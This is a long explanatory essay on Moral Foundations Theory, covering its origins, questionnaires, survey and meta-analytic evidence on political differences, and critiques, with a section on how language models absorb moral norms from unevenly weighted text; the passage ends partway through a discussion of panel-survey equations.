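# Moral Foundations Theory, political differences in moral norms, and whose values AI systems absorb from text

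## What Moral Foundations Theory says and how a language model learns norms from text

Moral Foundations Theory is a social psychology account of where moral judgments come from and why they differ. Its proponents hold that people judge right and wrong through several distinct sets of intuitions, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They later proposed liberty as another. They think everyone starts with the same foundations, but cultures and political groups build on them unequally. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and several colleagues developed the theory in the 2000s and soon applied it to American politics, arguing that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness while conservatives draw on all five of the original foundations.

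Researchers have since looked for that difference in questionnaires, sermons, news, and the answers of language models. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of human writing. A difference between people may not appear in their writing, or may appear there but not in a model trained on it. Judging either step requires knowing what the theory claims and how psychologists measure it.

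### Origins

For much of the later twentieth century, psychologists who studied morality focused on justice. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, gave people dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that may save his dying wife, and examined how they reasoned. He concluded that children everywhere progress toward an understanding of fairness as they practise seeing things from other people's perspectives. He placed respect for authority and loyalty to the group at a middle stage of this development. Carol Gilligan objected that morality had a second root, care for others, which Kohlberg could not derive from justice, and he eventually agreed. Kohlberg's student Elliot Turiel then defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare. He classed other rules, such as a school's dress code, as conventions, which even young children know can differ from place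 to place.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that people everywhere draw this line. In 1987 he and two colleagues compared residents of the Indian town of Bhubaneswar with Americans, asking about food, clothing and sex roles as well as harm and injustice. Some practices that the Americans considered local customs were universal obligations to the Indian groups. Shweder later sorted moral talk into three "ethics". In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and rights, and the typical wrongs are harm and injustice. In the ethic of community, a person holds a role in a family, caste or nation, and the typical wrong is a failure of duty or respect. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a soul in a body, and whatever degrades that soul is wrong even if nobody gets hurt.

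Turiel's side replied, plausibly, that Americans and people in Bhubaneswar may both condemn harm and disagree only about what causes it. In one of Shweder's cases, a widow eats fish. Americans found this harmless, but people in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stirs a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who acts on it offends her dead husband's spirit.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They wrote stories about private acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. They asked 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether the act hurt anyone, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be a bad custom in another country too.

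Adults named a victim other than the actor in only 13% of cases, and perceptions of harm did not differ significantly by city or class, but condemnation did. In each city, the poorer adults wanted to stop or punish the actor in about 60% of the harmless stories, compared with 19% to 35% for the university students who made up the richer groups. The gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which a participant had explicitly called the act both harmless and offensive. In Philadelphia, the figures were then 78% for the poorer group and 16% for the richer one. Each group had only 30 people, and in Philadelphia all the poorer participants were Black and all the richer ones White, so class coincided with race. The class gap also appeared in Porto Alegre, where every participant was White.

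Among the people who moralized these acts, feelings predicted judgments better than beliefs about harm did. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) built a general model on findings like these. In his best-known example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They mention emotional damage, then remember that there was none. Many end by saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt inferred that a quick intuition usually produces the moral judgment and that reasoning follows, largely to persuade others. In his model, the reasoner is more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. He offered the model as a plausible alternative to older ones, not as an established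 fact, and acknowledged that it most easily fits taboo cases like incest, which provoke strong feelings.

Moral Foundations Theory's list of basic moral intuitions began as a tally of other scholars' lists, and its length was always open to revision. For *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) took five works, two on human universals, two on cultural variation and one on the forerunners of morality in other primates. They listed the situations to which each author said people or chimpanzees react with approval or disapproval, and counted how many of the works included each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on their own and others' research, and mentioned the ingroup in a footnote as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) made the ingroup a full foundation and matched the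 five to Shweder's scheme, with harm and fairness underlying autonomy, ingroup and authority underlying community, and purity underlying divinity.

### The four claims

In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues reduced the theory to four claims and wrote that psychologists would have to abandon it if any of them turned out to be false.

The first is nativism, the claim that some of morality is innate. Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience"; genes give the moral mind an initial structure, which experience then revises. They compare moral learning to an experiment in which young rhesus monkeys watched a video of an adult reacting with fear to a toy snake or to plastic flowers. One viewing was enough to make them afraid of the snake, but the flowers had no effect. Graham and colleagues think that children similarly learn revenge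 easily and learn to love their enemies only with great difficulty. This is an argument by analogy. The monkeys' fear of snakes is evidence that evolution can prepare an animal to learn some things and not others, but it doesn't show whether humans are prepared to learn deference to authority.

The theory's second claim is that culture modifies people's innate moral tendencies. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods from early childhood, and as an adult she will bow to a respected politician without thinking about it. A girl in a secular American household is born with the same tendencies but gets no such practice. The theory's proponents call these tendencies "foundations" because they compare them to identical sets of stone platforms at a hundred sites, on which different peoples build different structures, sometimes using one platform and letting the others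 decay.

The third claim, intuitionism, is Haidt's 2001 model. The fourth is pluralism, the view that morality has more than one root. Human ancestors had to raise helpless children, cooperate without being cheated, hold coalitions together, live within hierarchies and avoid disease, and there is no particular reason to expect evolution to have solved all these problems with a single mechanism. Monists believe morality has one root, which Kohlberg thought was justice and some current psychologists think is harm.

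These claims can be separated more easily than the all-or-nothing test suggests. One could accept that there are several kinds of moral concern and that groups weigh them differently, while doubting that evolution shaped any of them. Most research on politics and on text depends only on that weaker position.

### The foundations and their two groups

| Foundation | Problem that may have shaped it | An everyday violation |
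|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting one's children | A man kicks a dog |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | An employee lies about the hours she worked |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | A player mocks his own team in front of the rival's fans |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | A man in court refuses to stand for the judge |
| Sanctity | Avoiding communicable disease | A swimmer urinates in a public pool |
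| Liberty (later candidate) | Not among the original five | A man forces his wife to change her religion |

Older publications use other names for some of these, such as "harm" for care, "ingroup" for loyalty and "purity" for sanctity.

Graham and colleagues distinguish the original triggers of a moral intuition, which shaped how it evolved, from its current triggers, which can be different. The care foundation evolved around the distress of one's own child, but now also responds to baby seals and cartoon characters. Similarly, a vending machine that keeps someone's money can trigger the fairness foundation. Without this distinction, the theory could explain little about modern politics, but it also gives theorists a lot of freedom in deciding which foundation a modern issue belongs to.

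Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they concern how individuals should treat one another. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which concern group cohesion. Sanctity fits this group, even though its typical violations involve a single body, because communities usually share rules about food, sex and worship, and these rules mark who belongs. Liberty, which Haidt proposed as a sixth foundation in 2012, falls outside both groups. Graham and colleagues did not expect the list to be final; they wrote that there might be dozens of foundations "or maybe only 5, but certainly more than one".

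### One act seen through each foundation

Suppose a man burns his country's flag at a demonstration. He bought the flag himself, the fire injures nobody, and two onlookers see the same thing.

In terms of care, burning the flag has no victim, except perhaps a war veteran in the crowd who is deeply upset by it. Fairness gives little reason to object, because the man has cheated no one, though it would matter if the police arrested him and ignored another protester who did the same. Loyalty gives the first clear objection, since he has publicly turned on his own group. Haidt and Graham note that people who moralize loyalty can see criticism of their country during a war as treason. Under authority, the burning shows contempt for the state and its institutions. Under sanctity, the man has defiled a sacred object, much as if he had spat on an altar. Under liberty, it would be wrong to force him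 to stop.

An onlooker who judges mainly by care, fairness and liberty will find little to condemn, while the other may see three separate wrongs. They agree that the cloth was burned and that nobody was injured, and no further fact about the event would resolve their disagreement.

In a similar story from the 1993 study, a woman finds an old national flag in her closet, cuts it up and cleans her bathroom with the rags. The researchers kept the act private because a public burning can distress bystanders, which would make it a harm even by Turiel's definition. Only 12% of adults named a victim other than the woman herself, and most of those said "the country". Yet half of the poorer Philadelphia adults thought someone should stop or punish her, while none of the university students did. In Recife, in Brazil's poorer northeast, 63% of the poorer adults and 23% of the students thought so.

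Turiel's concept of harm does not explain that gap, although a monist could reply that people who name "the country" as a victim do see it as one. The figures also don't show which foundation was at work, since someone who wanted to punish the woman may have been reacting to disloyalty, disrespect, desecration or some mixture of the three.

### The questionnaire and the vignettes

Politics prompted the first instrument for measuring the foundations separately, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ). As Haidt recounts in *Political Psychology*, a page about his research, the Democrats of Charlottesville, Virginia, invited him to explain why John Kerry had lost the 2004 presidential election, and he found the theory useful for doing so. The next year he, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek began work on the questionnaire.

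The standard Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong. One loyalty item, as worded in the American Press Institute's *Moral Foundations Theory Questionnaire*, is "Whether or not someone's action showed love for his or her country". In the second, people agree or disagree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". Each foundation has six items worth up to five points each, so scores run from 0 to 30. Even politically moderate Americans score higher on average for the individualizing foundations (20.2 for care and 20.5 for fairness) than for loyalty (16.0), authority (16.5) and sanctity (12.6), according to the scoring sheet by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*. A later revision, the MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

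The original MFQ has no liberty scale, so researchers who want one add their own items. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* describes nine liberty items. Six are about economic freedom, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth as they see fit, and three are about freedom of lifestyle.

A larger problem is that the MFQ mostly covers principles. People report what they believe matters to them, but someone who rates loyalty as highly relevant may still not mind when a colleague criticises the firm. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, a later instrument, therefore measure judgments of particular acts. There are 132 short scenarios, each beginning "You see", and people rate how wrong the behaviour is on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much more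 attractive than he is.

The psychologists who built the set also asked people for the main reason each act was wrong, to check that the scenario violated the intended foundation. They kept a scenario only if at least 60% chose that foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other one. They left out flags, crosses and other sacred objects, on the grounds that a symbol may become sacred for reasons that belong to a different foundation. The story of the flag and the bathroom is ambiguous in the same way.

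The results mostly supported the theory's divisions, with some surprises. Ratings of emotional cruelty and physical harm were not correlated closely enough to form a single care factor. The liberty scenarios formed a consistent factor only for coercion by parents, husbands and boyfriends, and those about domineering bosses and teachers did not fit well. This kind of liberty differs from the freedom to enjoy one's wealth. Each MFQ scale predicted the matching vignette ratings better than the other MFQ scales did, but the link was moderate, with standardized coefficients between 0.24 and 0.47 (1 would be roughly a perfect match). A person's loyalty score therefore depends partly on which test is used, and the same caution applies to a language model's score.

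### Describing judgments and endorsing them

All of this describes how people make moral judgments, not whether they judge well. Haidt said so explicitly of his own model in 2001, and he cited evidence that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad and even disastrous results in public policy. Graham and colleagues likewise call their project "descriptive, not normative".

The distinction matters most for the binding foundations. When Haidt and Graham urged their colleagues to recognize loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns, they were classifying motives. By this classification, a person who objects to flag burning out of loyalty has a moral reason rather than a merely selfish or fearful one, but may still be mistaken. An intuition's innate basis is also no reason to trust it. Haidt and Joseph point out that adults can teach racism by attaching disgust to a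 group of people, and that Hitler did so. So even if a language model reproduced Americans' moral judgments perfectly, whether it should base its answers on them would remain an open question.

### How a language model picks up norms

A language model learns norms in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. After each error, the model's internal numbers are adjusted slightly. The model can learn a norm against reading other people's letters without anyone writing it down as a rule, because many sentences in advice columns, novels, court reports and online arguments describe such behaviour and then use words like "rude" or "betrayed". A model that predicts these sentences well has learned the pattern. The result of pretraining is called a base model, and it can continue a sermon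 as readily as an activist's leaflet.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other models also compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The developer's instructions to these writers and judges, which few people help draft, strongly influence the assistant's answers.

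Neither stage weights people equally, as an opinion poll tries to do by giving every adult a similar chance of selection and counting each once. In a body of text, a columnist with thousands of articles outweighs a town of people who never publish, and a story that a hundred sites copy may count a hundred times unless the developer removes the duplicates.

Text also records what people say, which is not always what they believe. They write for an audience, keep unpopular opinions to themselves, and quote opponents to attack them. They also leave out what everyone takes for granted, so the news reports a theft but not the customers who paid. If nine in ten passages about flag burning condemned it, the share of people who condemn it might not be the same.

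## The 2009 studies of American liberals and conservatives, and later tests

The best-known evidence that American liberals and conservatives differ in their morals comes from Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. They used three surveys and a count of moral words in sermons to test the prediction that liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely more evenly on all five foundations.

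### Three surveys

The researchers recruited 1,613 adults for the first survey through Project Implicit, a research website that randomly assigns registered volunteers to a study each time they visit. The participants had already placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative; 902 were liberal and 264 were conservative. Each person rated how relevant 15 considerations, three for each foundation, were to their judgments of right and wrong. One fairness item was "Whether or not someone was denied his or her rights". The researchers avoided gun rights, gay rights and similar issues, because people might have answered as they thought a good liberal or conservative should. They also asked how relevant it was whether someone believed in astrology, and dropped the 65 people who rated this in the upper half of the relevance scale.

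The more conservative people were, the less relevant they found care and fairness, and the more relevant they found loyalty, authority and sanctity. These differences were moderate, with standardized coefficients for politics ranging from 0.16 to 0.34 in size after adjustment for age, gender, education and income. The coefficients for each of those four characteristics averaged less than 0.1 in size. The pattern was much the same among Americans, Britons and a mixed group from other countries.

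Relevance ratings record only what people believe matters to them, so the researchers added 20 statements to the second survey for people to agree or disagree with, four for each foundation. The respondents were 2,212 volunteers from the same website, all U.S. citizens or residents. One care statement was "It can never be right to kill a human being". An authority statement described a soldier who obeys an order he disagrees with because that is his duty, and a sanctity statement was that chastity is an important virtue for teenagers.

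The third survey asked people how much money they would need to break various moral norms in secret, with no bad consequences. It ran on YourMorals.org, the website through which the theory's proponents collect much of their data, under the title "What Would You Do for a Million Dollars?", and 8,193 people chose to take it. For each act, they could say they would do it for nothing, name a sum of up to a million dollars, or refuse any amount. The acts included kicking a dog hard in the head (care), throwing out a box of ballots to help a favoured candidate (fairness), burning their country's flag where nobody could see (loyalty), slapping their father, with his permission, in a comedy skit (authority), and receiving disease-free blood from a convicted child molester (sanctity).

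The table gives the standardized coefficients for politics in the second and third surveys. A positive number means that conservatives scored higher.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings (second survey) | Agreement with statements (second survey) | Price of a violation (third survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| Loyalty | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
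| Authority | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sanctity | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Loyalty is the oddest row, because liberals and conservatives hardly differed on whether loyalty was relevant but differed a great deal on the loyalty statements. The wording may be part of the reason. One loyalty statement says that the government should improve its own people's lives even if this sometimes harms other nations, which is close to a question about foreign policy. One authority statement says that men and women have different roles to play in society. A conservative could agree with either for political reasons, without relying on a moral intuition about loyalty or authority. Answers to the four loyalty statements were also only weakly related, with an internal consistency of 0.24, when psychologists usually want at least 0.7.

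The researchers checked that the result did not depend on how people understood the words "liberal" and "conservative". The second survey included a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person associates liberal or conservative politicians with themselves. Scores on this task correlated at 0.63 with participants' own labels and showed the same moral pattern.

The prices in the third survey fit only half of the prediction. Conservatives wanted considerably more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But people across the political spectrum wanted the most money for unfair acts, close to a million dollars on average. Once the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and religious attendance, conservatives wanted slightly more than liberals to violate care and fairness. Graham and colleagues suggested that conservatives prefer fixed rules and so resist putting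 a price on any wrong, while liberals are more used to weighing consequences. That may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and none of the three surveys tests it. The researchers had no data on religious attendance in the first two surveys, so the larger differences in the sanctity row for those surveys may partly reflect differences in churchgoing.

The third survey also included 1,034 libertarians, who were the most willing of any group to break taboos for money. They scored lowest on all five foundations, and their overall profile looked more like that of liberals than conservatives, so a single left-right scale does not describe them well.

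In the 2009 surveys, liberals favoured care and fairness over loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives weighed all five foundations more evenly, and strong conservatives came closest to weighing them equally. Popular summaries often turn this difference in weighting into a claim that liberals have two foundations and conservatives have five. But liberals did not, on average, call loyalty, authority and sanctity irrelevant, and people across the spectrum agreed that care and fairness were very relevant. The largest contrasts were between people at the two ends of the political scale.

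### Why the volunteers' differences were twice as large

All three samples were made up of people who had sought out a psychology website. Graham and colleagues warned against treating their figures as estimates for the American population, though they noted that an early report on a nationally representative sample had found the same pattern. The size of the difference in the general population remained unclear for another decade.

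In *Moral foundations and political orientation*, Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021) addressed this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They searched for every study, published or not, that had used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and asked people to place themselves politically. They found 605 effect sizes from 89 samples, with 33,804 participants who had no connection to YourMorals.org, and compared these with data from 192,870 people who had filled in the questionnaire on that site.

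Conservatives again scored lower than liberals on care and fairness and higher on the binding foundations, but the effects among the YourMorals.org volunteers were about double those in the independent samples. Young (2021) explains in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, a digest of the research for the British Psychological Society, that the independent samples gave similar enough results to make the website's figures the suspect ones. The site's visitors probably come because the subject interests them, and they are likely to be more open to new experience than most people and to hold more extreme beliefs.

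Extreme beliefs alone can hardly explain a doubling of the correlation. If the correlation between politics and a foundation is 0.2 in the general public, and the volunteers differ only in being more spread out politically, their positions would have to be more than twice as spread out as the public's to raise it to 0.4. A seven-point scale barely allows that, even if everyone chose one end or the other. So morals and politics must also be more tightly connected among the volunteers. Kivikangas and colleagues found that political interest accounted for part of the inflation. People who follow politics closely have had more opportunity to learn which moral positions go with which political label.

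In a summary he wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Kivikangas adds that people who are less invested in politics are more alike across the political divide, and that those who are more invested probably talk about it most and loudest. The website's data exaggerate the difference among Americans in general, but they may be a fair guide to the people who write about politics. Language models learn more from these people than from those who don't write about it.

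### Where the difference shrinks

In the 2021 meta-analysis, conservative men accounted for the overall link between conservatism and lower care scores. Conservative women were about as concerned with care as liberal women, so an average for all conservatives misdescribes about half of them.

The 2009 pattern also describes White Americans better than Americans as a whole. In the subsamples of Black Americans that came from representative surveys, conservatism was only very weakly associated with sanctity and authority. Kivikangas writes in the SPSP summary that Black and Hispanic liberals and conservatives who were not invested in politics "did not differ at all" on the foundations. The word "conservative" may mean something different to many Black Americans than it does to White Americans. Another possibility is that the questionnaire works differently for them, since other researchers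 have found that its items do not measure quite the same thing across racial and religious groups.

The results also depended on which kind of conservatism a study asked about. Someone who favours both low taxes and gay marriage has to average the two views on a single scale. When studies asked about economic and social views separately, care and fairness were more closely tied to economic views, and the binding foundations to social views. The scale's labels mattered too. Politics was more closely related to care when the ends were labelled left and right, and to sanctity when they were labelled liberal and conservative.

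The moral gap between political camps also varied by country. As Castilla-Estévez (2026) summarizes in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, it was wider in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries with enough data. Political terms also differ in meaning between countries. In Latvia and some other formerly communist countries, people associate conservatism with the left. The geographical coverage was thin, with 47 of the 89 samples coming from the United States and 17 from Europe. Kivikangas notes that the review had no studies from China, India or any African country.

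### Samples from 89 countries

Castilla-Estévez set out to fill that gap with a meta-analysis of 175 samples and 96,851 people in 89 countries, plus Hong Kong and Taiwan, excluding the United States. He published it in 2026, but his search for studies stopped at 2020. He used single left–right or liberal–conservative scales to measure politics and accepted several measures of the foundations, including the vignettes.

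The pooled correlations were similar in size to those of the 2021 meta-analysis. In the table, a positive correlation means that people further to the right scored higher. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random from the same sample, the one further to the right has the higher score. This would be 50% if politics made no difference. The chances are calculated from the correlations, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

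| Foundation | Pooled correlation | Shared variance | Chance that the person further right scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | 2% | 45% |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 6% | 42% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Authority | 0.39 | 15% | 63% |
| Sanctity | 0.36 | 13% | 62% |

These differences are real and respectably large by the standards of social psychology, but guessing a stranger's politics from a care score would be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin. Liberals and conservatives differ much more on authority and sanctity than on care. Of the popular beliefs that the left is compassionate and the right is dutiful, only the second has much support.

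Castilla-Estévez concludes that the theory's hypothesis holds outside the United States. It does on average, but the samples varied widely. From the variation he reports, we can estimate the range that would contain the true correlation in 95% of similar populations. For authority, the range is about 0.08 to 0.63, so the right scores higher almost everywhere, though the size of the difference varies greatly. For care, it is about −0.41 to 0.12, so in some populations the right probably scores as high as the left, or slightly higher.

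Some of this variation comes from how researchers collected the data. The meta-analysis includes one large set of YourMorals.org data, split by country, and those samples again showed stronger links between politics and most foundations. Castilla-Estévez points out that these respondents answered in English wherever they lived. A Moroccan or Latvian who fills in an English questionnaire on an American psychology website already has some connection to the English-speaking world, and may have absorbed its political categories too.

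The choice of instrument mattered about as much. Correlations were stronger with the standard 30-item MFQ than with the alternatives for every foundation except care. Castilla-Estévez's statistical model for loyalty combines the two effects. It implies a correlation of about 0.13 for a sample of average political leaning from outside YourMorals.org that took another instrument, and about 0.37 for a YourMorals.org sample that took the 30-item MFQ. The relationship can therefore look weak in one sample and fairly strong in another even if the people's morals don't differ. Castilla-Estévez sees the effect of the instrument as a possible sign that the scales have validity problems.

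The links for fairness and authority were stronger in countries with more individualist or egalitarian values, and the link for sanctity was weaker in more traditional countries. No measure of culture helped to explain the results for care or loyalty. The correlation for care was about 0.03 closer to zero for each additional ten percentage points of women in a sample, as the American findings would suggest. Unlike Kivikangas and colleagues, he found no significant difference between scales labelled "left" and "right" and scales labelled "liberal" and "conservative". He thinks cultural differences between the countries may explain the earlier result better than the labels do.

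### Two kinds of fairness

In 2009, Graham and colleagues conceded that conservatives might care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness. Some critics later objected that the theory ignored inequality in society. Others said it left out merit, the idea that people should get what they have earned. Two people who both say that fairness matters enormously may disagree about whether incomes should be equal or the hardest worker should earn the most.

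Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), accepted both criticisms and built a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology. The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Equality is the intuition that people should receive equal treatment and outcomes, measured by items such as "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income". Proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution, measured by items such as "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money".

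The rest of the questionnaire is also new. The researchers wrote 116 candidate statements and cut them down to 36, six for each foundation, over several rounds of testing. They tried the statements first in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, and then in 19 more countries. They dropped the relevance ratings because these had made the old scales less consistent. People now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5.

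The main cross-national data come from those 19 countries, which range from Argentina and Japan to Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. About 205 adults took part in each country, 3,902 in all, with quotas meant to reflect the population's mix of ages, genders and political views. Participants answered in local languages, unlike those in the YourMorals.org samples. But the panels were online, and PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports the researchers' caution that all participants were educated enough to complete an internet survey.

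Equality and proportionality proved to be separate concerns. The average correlation between them was 0.21, whereas it would be negative if they were opposite ends of one scale. The correlation was practically zero in Belgium and 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, where people who valued equality tended to value proportionality too.

Atari and colleagues used all six foundations together to predict where people placed themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. With the other scores held constant, a person who scored one point higher on equality stood 0.57 points further to the left, and a person who scored one point higher on proportionality stood 0.30 points further to the right. Authority had the largest effect toward the right, at 0.55 points. The effects of care (0.25 to the left), loyalty (0.24 to the right) and sanctity (0.13 to the right) were smaller. Sanctity looks weaker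 here than in the meta-analyses partly because people who score high on it tend to score high on authority as well, and here its effect is measured with authority held constant.

The greater concern for fairness that liberals showed in 2009 was probably in large part a greater concern for equality. The old fairness items concerned people being denied their rights, being treated differently from others or, in one case, profiting more than others, and most of these lean toward equality. Conservatives endorse another kind of fairness more than liberals do, but the first questionnaire hardly measured it. People at both political extremes also scored somewhat higher on equality than a linear trend from left to right would predict.

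Differences between countries were often much larger than these political ones. On a five-point scale, the average sanctity score was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland. Across the whole sample, Muslims averaged 3.94 on sanctity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. Comparisons of sanctity between countries need caution because too many of its items worked differently across countries to meet the researchers' own standard. The worst-performing item was the statement that people should treat the human body like a temple. The other five foundations met the standard, but a general habit of agreeing or of avoiding strong answers can still affect such averages. Japan had the lowest score of all 19 countries on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority, which seems more likely to reflect an answering habit than weaker morals in all five areas.

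The more serious problem for the theory is that its division into individualizing and binding foundations did not appear in most of the countries studied. Atari and colleagues looked at which foundations clustered together statistically. In American data, care and equality formed one group, and loyalty, authority, sanctity and proportionality formed another, which places merit with the binding foundations. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two groups. Peru had two different ones, with equality and sanctity on one side. In the remaining 16 countries, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Samples of about 200 people may be too small to reveal a weak division, and the American sample was more than twice that size. Still, the researchers concluded that the individualizing–binding distinction may not be universal. Other psychologists continue to rely on it. Wild, Fobi and Möhring, who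 tested the MFQ-2 on trainee teachers in Ghana in 2025, assume that its six scales feed into an individualizing and a binding orientation.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people rating principles and statements one at a time, so someone can call care, loyalty and authority all very important without saying which matters more. Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, had people in Britain and the United States compare moral violations with one another instead, and the political difference largely disappeared. They argue that liberals and conservatives can rate abstract principles differently and still have much the same intuitions about what is wrong.

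## Whether moral foundations explain political disagreement

Proponents of Moral Foundations Theory argue that liberals and conservatives disagree about immigration, policing and abortion because their moral intuitions differ. The survey correlation between foundation scores and political labels does not establish this. Both sides might care about harm but disagree about who suffers it. People might also adjust their stated morals to fit the politics they already hold, or they might disagree less about actual conduct than about abstract principles. Critics have defended each of these possibilities.

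### A single template of harm

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein argue that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm. According to their theory of dyadic morality, an act seems more immoral the more closely it matches a mental template of an agent intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues give an example from each end of the scale. A chief executive who burns a child alive fits the template almost perfectly, while a teething baby who bites the calloused hand of a fighting champion hardly fits it.

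Gray and Schein agree with Haidt that moral judgment is fast and intuitive, but they disagree with him about supposedly harmless wrongs. Womick and colleagues, who include Gray, point out that people do see some harm in the story of Julie and Mark. According to the dyadic theory, the act seems wrong because people perceive harm, whether or not the harm is real. Haidt treated this perception as a later justification.

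In 2022, Nicolas Restrepo Ochoa asked liberals and conservatives to rate how harmful and how immoral they found scenarios based on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Perceived harm predicted immorality ratings extremely well, whichever foundation the scenario was supposed to violate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who rate the same act on two similar scales may be expressing the same disapproval both times. The correlation also doesn't show whether people condemn an act because it seems harmful or see it as harmful because they condemn it.

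The theory also has to explain why people with the same template disagree about politics. Jesse Graham, a founder of Moral Foundations Theory, raised this objection in 2015. Gray and his colleagues answer that people make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. For example, many liberals see Black Americans as especially exposed to mistreatment, while many conservatives worry more about harm to the police. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies of such assumptions, grouped into beliefs about the environment, "the Othered", the powerful and the divine. More than 6,000 people took part, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). Liberals tended to divide the world into very vulnerable and hardly vulnerable groups, whereas conservatives saw everyone as about equally at risk.

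These assumptions predicted moral judgments and charitable behaviour. They also accounted for the link between ideology and moral judgment, "usually better than moral foundations" did. That comparison may favour them, because asking how easily the police can become victims is close to asking about the politics of policing. Womick and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose loyalty items concern patriotism and whose purity items concern religion and sex.

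The experimental evidence in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* is more telling. Changing people's assumptions about a target's vulnerability changed their moral evaluations, so beliefs about victims can cause moral judgments. But this does not rule out other causes, and a pluralist would expect the same result, since care is one of the foundations.

Graham and other defenders argued in 2018 that purity is a separate concern from harm. Womick and colleagues reply that researchers measure purity with bizarre scenarios, such as eating pizza off a corpse, and that people who find these acts wrong also find them harmful. They add that the questionnaire's data do not separate the foundations well. Loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88, while the average loyalty item loads at only 0.54 on its own foundation. These figures are not directly comparable, because a single item is much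 noisier than a whole factor, but 0.88 is still very high for two supposedly separate concerns.

The 1993 study of stories about harmless acts is better evidence for defenders of Moral Foundations Theory, because condemnation differed by social class while perceived harm did not. Those who think all moral judgment rests on perceived harm would have to argue that the researchers' questions about who was hurt didn't capture how much harm people perceived.

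The two theories may partly describe different steps in a judgment. *Representations of moral violations* proposes that Moral Foundations Theory explains which acts a person counts as moral violations, while Turiel's theory describes the features people then ascribe to those acts, including intrinsic harmfulness. In the paper's three studies, political orientation predicted both. If the proposal is right, a conservative who objects to an act as disloyal will usually also find it harmful, so the strong link between harm and condemnation cannot settle the dispute.

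One can reject the five foundations without reducing morality to harm. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and he uses game theory to distinguish the problems. His theory of morality as cooperation has seven parts: family, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Unlike the original five foundations, it treats family and property as separate parts, but it has no part for sanctity. Researchers who start from Curry's list may therefore find different moral gaps between left and right.

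### Whether ideology comes first

If moral intuitions produce political views, people's foundation scores today should help to predict their politics later. Panel surveys, which question the same people more than once, let researchers test this. They predict each person's politics in the second round from that person's politics and foundation score in the first. Then they do the reverse, predicting the second foundation score from the same two first-round measures. With F for a foundation score, P for politics, and a number for the round, the two equations are:

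F₂ = aF₁ + bP₁

P₂ = cP₁ + dF₁

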